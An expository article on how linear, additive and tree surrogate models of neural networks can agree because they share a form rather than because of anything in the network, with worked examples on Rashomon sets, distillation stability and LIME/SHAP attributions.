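# Spurious consensus among surrogate models that share an inductive bias

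## What is a surrogate, and why trust what all good surrogates agree on?

A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst builds to imitate a complicated one, usually a neural network. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell how it works by reading them. People can instead inspect a surrogate, such as a short set of rules or a weighted sum of the inputs. But many different surrogates can imitate the same network about equally well, and they often disagree about how it works. A common remedy is to believe only what all the good ones agree on. This fails when the surrogates agree because they share a form. Such agreement is called spurious consensus, and it would have appeared whether or not the network has the property in question.

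### Surrogates, families and fidelity

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, the target network f. The network takes an applicant's income, existing debt, length of credit history and some twenty other facts, and outputs a probability of repayment. A regulator wants to know why the bank refuses certain people, so the bank's analysts run the network on several thousand applications, record the outputs, and fit a small decision tree to them. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions ("is income below 30,000?") that ends in leaves, each with its own prediction. If a tree with eight leaves reproduces most of the network's decisions, the regulator can read the whole tree in a minute.

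The tree is a surrogate, written g. The surrogate family F is the set of all models of the chosen form, here all trees with at most eight leaves. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an early algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network.

The analysts fit their tree to the network's outputs and ignore whether the applicants repaid. They want fidelity, a close match between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no decisions, *NN2Rules* (2022) uses the simplest measure, the fraction of test inputs on which surrogate and network give the same decision. For numerical outputs, the mean squared difference measures fidelity. High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy, which is the match to real outcomes. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017),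 a network that predicted cars' fuel economy had a mean squared error of 13.77 against the real figures, while the tree extracted from it had an error of only 2.37 against the network. A linear surrogate in *Faithful to What?* (2025) scored 0.92 for its match to a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but underperformed on the actual costs.

Every family also has an inductive bias, meaning that the family or its fitting procedure favors some answers before anyone has run the network. A tree with eight leaves has seven splits, so it can use at most seven of the bank's twenty-odd inputs. A linear model gives an extra thousand of income the same effect for every applicant. Fitting procedures add their own bias. For example, the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, tends to pick one input arbitrarily from a correlated group. An analyst cannot avoid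 inductive bias by choosing more carefully, because requiring a surrogate to be readable already restricts its form.

### Equally faithful surrogates that disagree

Write L(g, f) for the average error of surrogate g against the network f, and g\* for the best fit in the family. The Rashomon set is everything in the family that does nearly as well:

R(ε) = { g ∈ F : L(g, f) ≤ L(g\*, f) + ε }

The tolerance ε is the analyst's choice. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

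*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) puts an absolute limit on the error, so the set of models it accepts can be empty. If it is, the analyst knows at once that the family is inadequate. The relative definition above always accepts g\*, however badly g\* imitates the network. It therefore doesn't reveal the family misfit, which is the error that remains even at g\*.

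The simplest reason equally faithful surrogates can disagree is that inputs are correlated. Suppose a network weights income (x₁) and savings (x₂) equally, so its score is x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are scaled to variance 1 with a correlation of 0.99. The surrogate (1 + a)x₁ + (1 − a)x₂ differs from the network by a(x₁ − x₂), which gives a mean squared error of 0.02a². The surrogate is 2x₁ at a = 1, which ignores savings, and 2x₂ at a = −1, which ignores income. Both have an error of 0.02 against a total variance of 3.98 in the network's scores, so each accounts for 99.5% of the variation.

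Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, cites an exhaustive search for small decision trees on data about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The search found over 1,000 trees within one percent of the best performance. They had substantially different structures and used the variables differently. Someone who fits a single tree and reads off its top question therefore learns about only one of these trees, and others may start with a different question.

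### The consensus rule

The natural response, which Laberge and colleagues state as a motto, is to "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". A consensus, in this sense, is a property that every member of the Rashomon set has. There are several ways to apply this rule, and they provide different guarantees.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply this idea to the importance of a variable. For a single model, they shuffle the variable's values among the records, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and divide the model's error after shuffling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the whole Rashomon set. If the bottom of the range is well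 above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable. If the top is close to 1, none relies on it much. The range does not depend on which algorithm the analyst uses to pick a model from the class, so it removes the bias of the fitting procedure but not the bias of the class.

Fisher and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS, whose workings they could not inspect. They fitted the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a flexible class of kernel models, which predict from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases. Among the good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good model in the class therefore relied on age and record, while some made no use of race or sex.

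Applying the range to COMPAS assumes that the class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on the variables as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues call the general version of this assumption a "nearly correct model class". It is weaker than assuming that the class contains the true model, because a good model only has to match the true model's reliance on the variable. But the range can't be used to check the assumption, and they found that it may well fail here. The upper end of the range, 3.61, is the highest value that any model in their class can reach, good or bad, because they limited the models' complexity. COMPAS may rely on age and record more heavily than that.

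They also simulated violations of the assumption. The true function had a quadratic bend of adjustable strength, and the class contained only linear models. The intervals covered the true reliance as often as they should up to a strength of 0.3, but not at 0.4 or above. Yet in every scenario, at least 95.9% of the intervals contained the class's own range. The intervals were therefore still reliable for the linear models when they were no longer reliable for the function those models stood in for. Larger samples generally made coverage of the true reliance worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer.

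For individual predictions, Laberge and colleagues compute feature attributions for the good models in a class. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The researchers keep an input only if its score has the same sign in every good model, and they rank one input above another only if every one of these models does. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs have no ranking.

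Requiring every model to agree, rather than 999 out of 1,000, prevents circular rankings (A above B, B above C, C above A), which majority voting can produce. Also, if even one dissenting model meets the standard for a good model, that is enough to put the claim in doubt. In a small experiment in the paper, five neural networks were trained on data in which two inputs played perfectly symmetrical roles. Four of them ranked one input above the other, and the dissenter had the second-lowest error of the five. Because the inputs were symmetrical, it was correct to drop the ranking, which a majority vote would have kept.

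For additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, the check has an exact solution. The Rashomon set is an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares fit, and any attribution ranges over

(its value at the best fit) ± c·√(ε − L_min)

where L_min is the lowest error in the class and c depends on the data and on the attribution in question. The good models agree on a sign when the best fit's value exceeds the margin. So a consensus of this kind is a fact about the best fit in the family with some room for error around it. Shrink the tolerance until ε equals L_min, and everything true of the best fit becomes unanimous.

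The formal guarantee is only that any ranking in the partial order also appears in the rankings that result from averaging over an ensemble of models in the set. This makes the method more cautious than its rivals. It doesn't assume that the truth lies near the class, so its results don't support conclusions about the truth. Laberge and colleagues found that their own kernel models of COMPAS disagreed over the sign of race's contribution in a comparison of two defendants, and agreed that age mattered most. They warned against reading either result as fact about COMPAS, since their models had seven inputs and COMPAS uses 137.

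Both methods take the Rashomon set as given by one dataset. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* that this set can depend heavily on the sample. When they resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times, the number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, where 0 means unimportant. In another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would have led an analyst with only that sample to conclude that every good model needs the variable.

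Their remedy is to average over resamples. For each resample they compute the Rashomon set and record the share of its members for which variable j has importance at most k:

RID_j(k) = average over resamples of |{ g ∈ R : importance of j in g ≤ k }| / |R|

This gives a full distribution of importance, while model class reliance gives only the two endpoints of a range. Strict consensus is the special case where the whole distribution lies on one side of some value.

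Donnelly and colleagues prove that enough resampling brings the estimate close to the class's own distribution, with no assumption about how close the class comes to the truth; 738 resamples put it within 0.05 with 95% confidence. To extend the result to the process that generated the data, they also assume that the good models' errors approach those of the true process, and that models that match the true process in error also match it in importance. In simulations with known processes, the method's intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time, which suggests that these assumptions can hold. But where a sizeable family misfit remains, only the result about the class applies.

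### When the target is a network

Apart from the COMPAS studies, these methods mostly serve people who want to learn something about their data, such as which genes predict a disease. These people also worry about which network they happen to have trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a Rashomon set of networks. The regulator in the loan example doesn't have this worry, because the bank uses one particular network, but still has to decide which surrogate to believe about it.

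The regulator is better off in other ways too. Data are finite and noisy, and they often lack variables that matter, a problem to which *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the Rashomon approach. An analyst with access to the network knows every input and can obtain as many noiseless outputs as the budget allows. TREPAN exploits this. As *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes it, whenever a branch of the growing tree has too few examples, the algorithm queries the network for more. (One formula needs adjusting. The network's error against itself is zero, so the reliance ratio has no value for the network, and the analyst must use the difference between the two errors, a variant that Fisher and colleagues also give.)

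In Parikh's classification, disagreement from small samples and noise disappears as data accumulate, but disagreement from restricting the class to models that exclude the truth can persist forever. Surrogates are nearly always restricted this way on purpose, because one that could reproduce the network exactly would usually be as hard to read as the network. So unlimited queries remove sampling error but not family misfit. The theory in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* suggests that extracted trees become more stable as the number of samples grows, but stability does not make them correct. Fisher and colleagues' linear models were wrong even though more data also made their results more certain.

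Suppose the bank's network counts debt against applicants with low incomes and in favour of applicants with high ones. The analysts use only additive surrogates, in which debt makes the same contribution whatever the income. However often they query the network and however wide they set the tolerance, their surrogates will all agree that the effect of debt does not depend on income. The Rashomon set is useful for studying how much debt counts on average, because its members can differ on that, but they cannot differ on whether income changes the effect. A short proof shows that such agreement can be wholly independent of the network. A class may mix several forms of model, as Fisher and colleagues note and as *CASHomon Sets* (2026) does in practice. Within a single family like this one, though, no model can disagree on this point, so the consensus rule, which relies on disagreement to reveal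 mistakes, cannot catch the error.

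## How can a family's form produce agreement by itself?

The bank's additive surrogates all agree that income does not change the effect of debt, because the definition of an additive model rules out such an interaction. Surrogates can also agree because every good member of the family lies close to the same best fit, or because the fitting procedure resolves near-ties the same way on every run. In all three cases, the network may lack the property that the surrogates agree on.

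### Agreement by definition

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as with debt and income in the bank's network. A linear model, g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, contains no interactions. The consensus "there are no interactions" therefore holds for every linear surrogate, good or bad, at every tolerance, and an analyst could state it before anyone had trained the network.

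The smaller the family, the more its members agree on by definition. In the smallest useful family, every model outputs a constant, so all members agree that no input matters, and the single best fit is the network's average output. No one would use a constant to explain a network, but milder restrictions also increase agreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats all explanations of networks as surrogate models, recommends restricting the class of admissible explanations when too many different ones fit equally well. It also recommends that researchers report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. Otherwise, readers can easily mistake the resulting agreement for a discovery.

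### Agreement on the best fit

A family may contain members that disagree with the consensus but fit too badly to count. Consider a very small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability:

f = 3x₁ + x₁x₂

| x₁ | x₂ | Network f | Best linear fit 3x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

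Flipping x₂ always changes the network's output by 2. The direction of the change depends on x₁, so the average effect of x₂ is zero.

A linear surrogate b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ has a mean squared error of

L = b₀² + (b₁ − 3)² + b₂² + 1

The network's outputs have a variance of 10, and the best fit, 3x₁, explains 90% of it. The remaining 1 is the family misfit, which comes from the term x₁x₂. The best fit also has the same sign as the network's output on every input. If a bank used the network to approve every applicant with a positive score, this surrogate would reproduce all of its decisions.

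With the tolerance set at 0.01, every surrogate in the Rashomon set must satisfy b₀² + (b₁ − 3)² + b₂² ≤ 0.01, so b₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Flipping x₂ therefore changes the output of any good linear surrogate by at most 0.2, a tenth of the change in the network's output. The family also contains surrogates that give x₂ more weight, such as 3x₁ + x₂, but that one explains only 80% of the variance, which is too little to qualify. The good surrogates therefore agree in wrongly giving x₂ almost no importance.

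The same thing happens in any convex family, meaning one in which every weighted average of two members is also a member. Linear models form such a family, and so do additive models. Write ‖f − g‖² for the mean squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and M = ‖f − g\*‖² for the family misfit. Then, for every g in the family,

‖f − g‖² ≥ M + ‖g − g\*‖²

To prove this, move a fraction t of the way from the best fit g\* towards g. The resulting model g\* + t(g − g\*) is a weighted average of two members, so it belongs to the family and its error cannot be below M. Its error is

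M − 2tA + t²‖g − g\*‖²

where A is the average of (f − g\*)(g − g\*) over the inputs. Since this is at least M, 2A can be no larger than t‖g − g\*‖². That must hold for every positive t, however small, so A cannot be positive. Setting t = 1 gives ‖f − g‖² = M − 2A + ‖g − g\*‖², which is at least M + ‖g − g\*‖².

A surrogate in the Rashomon set has an error of at most M + ε. Combining the two inequalities gives

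M + ‖g − g\*‖² ≤ M + ε, and so ‖g − g\*‖ ≤ √ε

Because the misfit cancels, every good surrogate lies within √ε of the best fit, and any two lie within 2√ε of each other, whether the misfit is 0.001 or 1,000. Their agreement therefore gives no information about how much of the network the whole family leaves out.

For linear models the first inequality is an equality, so the Rashomon set depends on the network only through the best fit. If we replace the example network with 3x₁ + k·x₁x₂, the best linear fit is 3x₁ for every k, so the set of good surrogates does not change with k either. At k = 0 the network's output does not depend on x₂, and the surrogates are right to give x₂ almost no weight. At k = 10, flipping x₂ changes the output by 20, but the same surrogates still give it almost no weight. Only the misfit, k², differs. It rises from 0 to 100, so the best fit at k = 10 explains about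 8% of the variance.

The exact formula for linear surrogates has the same feature. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, give it for squared error with a penalty λ on the squared coefficients, a case that *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) had proved earlier. The Rashomon set consists of all coefficient vectors θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

where θ̂ holds the best fit's coefficients, X is the table of inputs and I is the identity matrix. This is again an ellipsoid centred on the best fit. Its size and shape depend on the inputs, the penalty and the tolerance, and the network's outputs affect only where its centre lies. Additive models that cut each input into fixed bins have a convex Rashomon set too, as *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) explains, and an ellipsoid approximates it.

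The theorem guarantees agreement on outputs, which is weaker than agreement on coefficients. In the earlier example with income and savings, 2x₁ and 2x₂ had very different coefficients but nearly the same outputs. Correlated inputs stretch the ellipsoid in directions where the coefficients change but the outputs barely do. An analyst may therefore see models disagree widely about the coefficients of correlated inputs and conclude that the Rashomon set is diverse, even though all its members lack the same interaction.

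The cancellation also depends on how the analyst sets the tolerance. If every surrogate must have an error below a fixed limit E, as in Laberge and colleagues' method, the bound becomes ‖g − g\*‖² ≤ E − M. A larger misfit M then leaves a smaller set, so a worse family produces more agreement, until no surrogate passes at all. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts every model whose error is within a set percentage ε of the best model's. In a convex family with squared error, that rule would allow a distance of √(εM), so a worse family would produce less agreement. The amount of agreement is therefore a poor guide to the misfit, which the analyst can measure directly as the error of the best surrogate.

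*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this remaining error the "residual risk" and recommends reporting it. The paper distinguishes misspecification, where even the best admissible explanation fits poorly, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A consensus is evidence against non-identifiability, but the family may still be misspecified, as it is in the example above.

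The best fit also depends on which inputs the analyst averages over. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) therefore defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose x₁ equals +1 in 90% of cases instead of half. The best linear fit to the same network is now 3x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the consensus among good surrogates changes from "x₂ hardly matters" to "x₂ raises the output", even though x₂ lowers the output in the other 10% of cases.

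### What changes for trees

Decision trees with a limited number of leaves are not a convex family, because the average of two eight-leaf trees usually needs more than eight leaves. The proof therefore fails at its first step. For single-split trees and the network f = x₁ + x₂, with the same inputs as before, the best tree that splits on x₁ outputs x₁, the best tree that splits on x₂ outputs x₂, and each has an error of 1. Both are best fits, so the mean squared difference between them is 2 even at a tolerance of zero. Their average would have an error of 0.5, but no tree with one split can produce it.

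A small change in the network can make this disagreement disappear. If the network is 1.01x₁ + x₂, the best tree that splits on x₂ has an error of 1.0201, while the best tree that splits on x₁ has an error of 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, every good tree now splits on x₁ and ignores x₂. If the network is x₁ + 1.01x₂, every good tree splits on x₂ and ignores x₁.

Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, proves a general version of this result for squared error. It covers families that contain every positive multiple of each member and can improve on an output of zero for any non-zero target. If such a family cannot fit every target exactly, some targets have more than one best fit, and arbitrarily small changes in a target can cause arbitrarily large changes in the set of best fits. Christof applies the theorem to neural networks and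 splines. Small regression trees also meet the conditions if some input takes a different value in every example, because multiplying the leaf values gives another tree of the same shape and one well-placed cut is enough to improve on zero.

Good trees can therefore differ greatly. Arslan and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can exceed 10¹² trees with only ten inputs and a depth of four. Agreement among good trees is somewhat more informative than agreement among good linear models, because the geometry of the family guarantees agreement only for the linear models.

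But the misfit between the trees and the network still cancels. If the analyst fixes the splits and lets only the leaf values vary, the trees form a convex family again. The full Rashomon set is then a collection of clusters, one for each arrangement of splits whose error is close enough to that of the best arrangement. The distance from the best arrangement to the network does not matter. For instance, no path through an eight-leaf tree has more than seven splits, so the tree's outputs are uncorrelated with the product of eight independent inputs of ±1. Adding any multiple of that product to the network changes the error of every eight-leaf tree by the same amount, so the Rashomon set and its consensus stay the same.

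### Agreement through the fitting procedure

Sometimes the family contains an excellent surrogate that the fitting procedure never finds. Standard software grows decision trees greedily, choosing the split with the largest immediate improvement at each step. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the widely used library scikit-learn, states that greedy algorithms cannot guarantee the best tree, and that trees have difficulty learning XOR, where the output depends on whether two inputs match.

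The network f = x₁x₂ is an XOR problem. Splitting on either input gives two groups that each have an average output of zero, so the error does not fall. A greedy algorithm that requires a minimum improvement therefore stops immediately and returns a single leaf with the value 0 every time the analyst refits the tree on a new, large sample. All the fitted trees imply that neither input matters. But a tree with four leaves reproduces the network exactly, so the family misfit is zero and the agreement comes entirely from the search.

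Procedures also have to break ties. Lemaître (2018), in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, explained that when two inputs offer equally good splits, scikit-learn shuffles their order and takes the first. Lemaître also mentioned a proposal to make the program choose the same input every time. Repeated runs with shuffling reveal that the two inputs are interchangeable. If the program always chose the same input, all the trees would use it, and an analyst could easily conclude that the network ignores the other.

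Near-ties among correlated inputs cause a similar problem for the lasso. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when two inputs are equally good stand-ins for an important hidden quantity, the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability. Refitting on new samples would expose this. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) makes the selection more consistent by weighting the inputs according to a ranking of their predictive power. This helps someone who needs a stable list of inputs, but when two inputs are nearly interchangeable, the ranking partly produces the agreement. Tibshirani explains in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) that the lasso's criterion may also have several minimizers when there are more inputs than examples, although the minimizer is almost certainly unique if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. If there are several, the result depends on the software.

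A procedure can also favour a whole type of input. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* describes simulations in which no input carried information about the outcome. Traditional greedy trees still tended to select inputs with more possible cut points, because each cut point is another chance to find a good split by luck. In the loan example, this would favour income, which takes thousands of values, over a yes-or-no question about home ownership.

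Searching the whole Rashomon set avoids this type of agreement. The algorithm of Arslan and colleagues lists trees from best to worst, so it would list the four-leaf tree for x₁x₂ first. But linear surrogates of 3x₁ + x₁x₂ still agree even when the search is complete.

### When is a consensus evidence?

A likelihood ratio measures how much a consensus should change an analyst's mind:

likelihood ratio = P(consensus, if f has the property) / P(consensus, if f lacks it)

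The analyst multiplies the prior odds of the property by this ratio to get the posterior odds. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 9 raises the probability to 90%, while a ratio of 1 leaves it at 50%. A consensus with a ratio of 1 is spurious because it is uninformative.

If the agreement follows from the family's definition, both probabilities and their ratio are 1. No linear surrogate can provide evidence about whether the network it approximates contains interactions.

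If the agreement comes from a shared best fit, the ratio depends on what else the network might be doing. Suppose the good linear surrogates agree that x₂ hardly matters, and the analyst wants to know whether this is true of the network. If the only alternative is that the network computes 3x₁ + x₁x₂, the surrogates would agree either way, so the ratio is 1. If the only alternative is 3x₁ + x₂, the best fit would give x₂ a weight of 1, so the surrogates would agree that x₂ hardly matters only if that were true. In practice the analyst has to consider both alternatives. If a quarter of the networks in which x₂ matters use it only through an interaction that averages to zero, the ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, which raises an even chance that x₂ hardly matters to 80%.

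The figure of a quarter is a judgement about networks, and the surrogates cannot supply it. Counting how many surrogates agree does not help. If a thousand linear surrogates all give x₂ a small weight, a single fact about the best fit explains all of those weights, so they are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

The same surrogates are strong evidence that the effect of x₂ averages to nearly zero over the chosen inputs, because a sizeable average effect would have changed the best fit. However, they cannot support the further conclusion that x₂ has no effect.

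A spurious consensus may still be true. The linear surrogates of 3x₁ + k·x₁x₂ all show no interaction, and at k = 0 they are right. But they would show the same at k = 1, so their agreement is not evidence that the interaction is absent. A regulator who learns that only additive surrogates support the bank's claim about debt should return to whatever odds seemed reasonable before seeing them. Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from flipping x₂ in the network itself and measuring the change. Surrogates from another family may also help if that family does not share the bias, since *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with matching predictions often differ in their explanations because they belong to different classes.

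### Why stability is no defence

More data reduce a surrogate's sampling error but not the misfit caused by its family's form. Surrogates refitted on new data can therefore agree and still be wrong, though analysts often trust a surrogate more when refitting gives the same result. If a network computes 3x₁ + x₁x₂ and an analyst fits a linear surrogate to n examples, the estimated weight of x₂ varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.001 with a million. With a million examples, the refitted surrogates are almost identical and give x₂ almost no weight, even though flipping x₂ changes the network's output by 2.

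Researchers have sought this kind of stability in distilled trees, which are trees fitted to a model's outputs. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) worried that these trees depended on which examples the analyst happened to generate. They built trees to imitate a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, but their method for stabilising splits works for any model that can label new examples.

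At each split, their algorithm compares the best candidate with its rivals and estimates the probability that a new sample would favour a different one. If the total probability is too high, it generates more examples, has the forest label them, and tests again. It makes new examples by adding small random changes to real records, and Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 of them per split. They built 100 trees for the same forest in this way, and another 100 from fixed samples nine times the size of the training data. Some of their results were:

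| Data | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, split test | Runs that gave the commonest tree, split test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate simulation crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine quality | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The split test greatly improved stability on most of the datasets, but not fidelity. On yes-or-no tasks, the trees matched the forest on more than 80% of cases with or without the test, and the difference was not significant. On tasks with several classes, they matched it on about 80% of cases either way. An analyst who got the same tree in 86 of 100 runs therefore had no more reason to think it matched the forest than one who got 100 different trees.

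A second test in the same paper checks whether the forest's outputs still vary within a leaf by more than chance would explain. In both case studies, the test still detected such variation when the trees reached their maximum depth. The stable trees therefore left out real structure in the forest. Zhou and colleagues reported that trees of more than five levels "continue to uncover real signal".

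*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a more direct way to reach the same goal. Its algorithm generates new examples many times at each node, records the best split each time, and uses the split that comes up most often.

The split test works only for trees. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the idea to any family from which an analyst can collect candidates. Their method groups candidate surrogates by structure, takes the best one in each group, and checks whether a new sample would still favour the overall winner. To separate the winner from a single rival, it needs a sample of more than

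n = 2Z²σ² / d²

where d is the difference between their average losses, σ² is the variance of that difference across examples, and Z is a constant set by the confidence level. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the sample. Because d is a difference between two losses, an error that raises both by the same amount has no effect on it, so the test can declare a clear winner among surrogates that all miss the same thing.

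The method made the results much more repeatable. On a mammography dataset, the most common tree structure appeared in 44% of runs before stabilisation and 100% after. On a breast cancer dataset, the share rose from 11% to 94% for trees and from 33% to 100% for rule lists. With trees of depth seven, the method failed to stabilise the breast cancer results, because many structures performed almost equally well and separating them would have taken too many examples to be feasible. The tight limit on the surrogates' complexity therefore made agreement achievable, and such limits also often cause misfit.

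The 2022 paper also ran the 2018 method on the mammography data, with the same setup and maximum depth. The older method returned the same tree in 80% of runs, and that tree used only three inputs: irregular shape, circumscribed margin and an age of at least 60. The newer method returned the same tree in every run, using those three inputs and three more. Someone who repeated either method many times would have seen a consistent answer, but the two trees differ on whether the forest's decisions depend on a tumour's spiculated margin.

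## What do linear and additive surrogates agree on whatever the network does?

Analysts who want to know why a network gave a particular output usually run a feature attribution method, most often LIME or SHAP. Careful analysts run several and trust what they agree on. Nearly all the popular methods fit a linear model to the network, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, even though LIME comes from curve fitting and SHAP from game theory. None of these methods can represent an interaction, and several can give identical scores to networks that work differently.

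### How LIME and SHAP arrive at one number per input

LIME explains one output at a time. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps for an image:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar colour.
2. Make new images (1,000 by default) by switching each patch on or off with probability ½. A patch that is off shows only its average colour.
3. Run the network on every new image.
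4. Give each new image a weight, which is larger when more patches are on.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are on.

The last step chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ πᵢ(f(xᵢ) − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where xᵢ is a new image, πᵢ is its weight, zᵢ records which patches are on, and λ is a small penalty on large coefficients. Each patch's coefficient is its score.

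SHAP treats the inputs as players who share a payoff. For any subset S of the inputs, let v(S) be the network's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. The score of input i, called its Shapley value, is its average contribution over all subsets of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − 1 − |S|)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weights amount to adding the n inputs in random order and averaging the change when i arrives.

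*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) applies this to the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the inputs are independent and average zero. If x₂ is set before x₃, it adds nothing, because x₃ still averages zero. If x₂ is set after x₃, it adds 2. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so x₂ scores 1. By the same reasoning, x₃ scores 1, and x₁ scores 1 because it always adds 1. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has the same scores at this point, but raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first function by 2 and the second by 1.

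Three inputs have eight subsets, each with its own value v(S), and SHAP condenses these into three scores. With twenty inputs it condenses over a million values into twenty scores. SHAP therefore discards most of the information about how inputs combine, and so does LIME's linear model.

### Eight methods from one family

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods each pick the linear model g that minimises the average of a loss ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), where f is the network, x₀ is the input under examination and ξ is a random change to that input. The methods differ only in the changes they make (the "neighbourhood") and in the loss. A squared-error loss compares the outputs of f and g, while a gradient-matching loss compares their slopes.

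The last column below shows the result of applying each method to x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). Inputs that are off are set to zero, and LIME's weights are all equal.

| Method | Changes to the input | Loss | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Squared error | 1, 2, 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | 1, 2, 2 |
| Vanilla Gradients | Add Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient matching | 1, 2, 2 |
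| Gradient × Input | Multiply the input by a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching | 1, 2, 2 |
| Occlusion | Single out one input at a time | Squared error | 1, 2, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | 1, 1, 1 |
| LIME | Switch inputs off at random, with exponential weights | Squared error | 1, 1, 1 |
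| KernelSHAP | Switch inputs off at random, with Shapley weights | Squared error | 1, 1, 1 |

LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients all score the three inputs equally, while the other five methods all score x₂ and x₃ twice as high as x₁. An analyst who ran only one of these groups would see complete agreement, but neither set of scores reveals the interaction. The equal scores also fit x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the unequal scores also fit x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2, which has the same output at this point and no interactions.

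For one pair of methods, agreement is a theorem. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over noisy copies of the input. C-LIME is a simplified LIME that draws Gaussian samples, weights them equally and fits a linear model without a penalty. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that with enough samples both converge to

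Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy copy of the input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the score of input i is cov(f(a), aᵢ)/σ². For the function x₁x₂ at the point (0, 0), both covariances are zero, so both methods give both inputs a score of zero. The two methods would match for any function, so a match shows only that the analyst drew enough samples.

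Garreau and Mardaoui found a looser link between LIME and Integrated Gradients. For sufficiently smooth networks, LIME's score for a patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. It uses d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in the family G can achieve when approximating the network f. If an explanation from G fits the network to within ε throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its loss reaches at least d(f, G). This is because the explanation is a member of G, so its worst-case loss cannot be lower than d(f, G). When the network is linear, d(f, G) is zero and one linear explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, every linear explanation fails somewhere, and switching between the eight methods only changes where the failure occurs.

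The same applies to tests of explanations. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy, then altered the inputs that each method had ranked as unimportant. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set those inputs to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. Each group did best on the kind of change that its methods use to build explanations.

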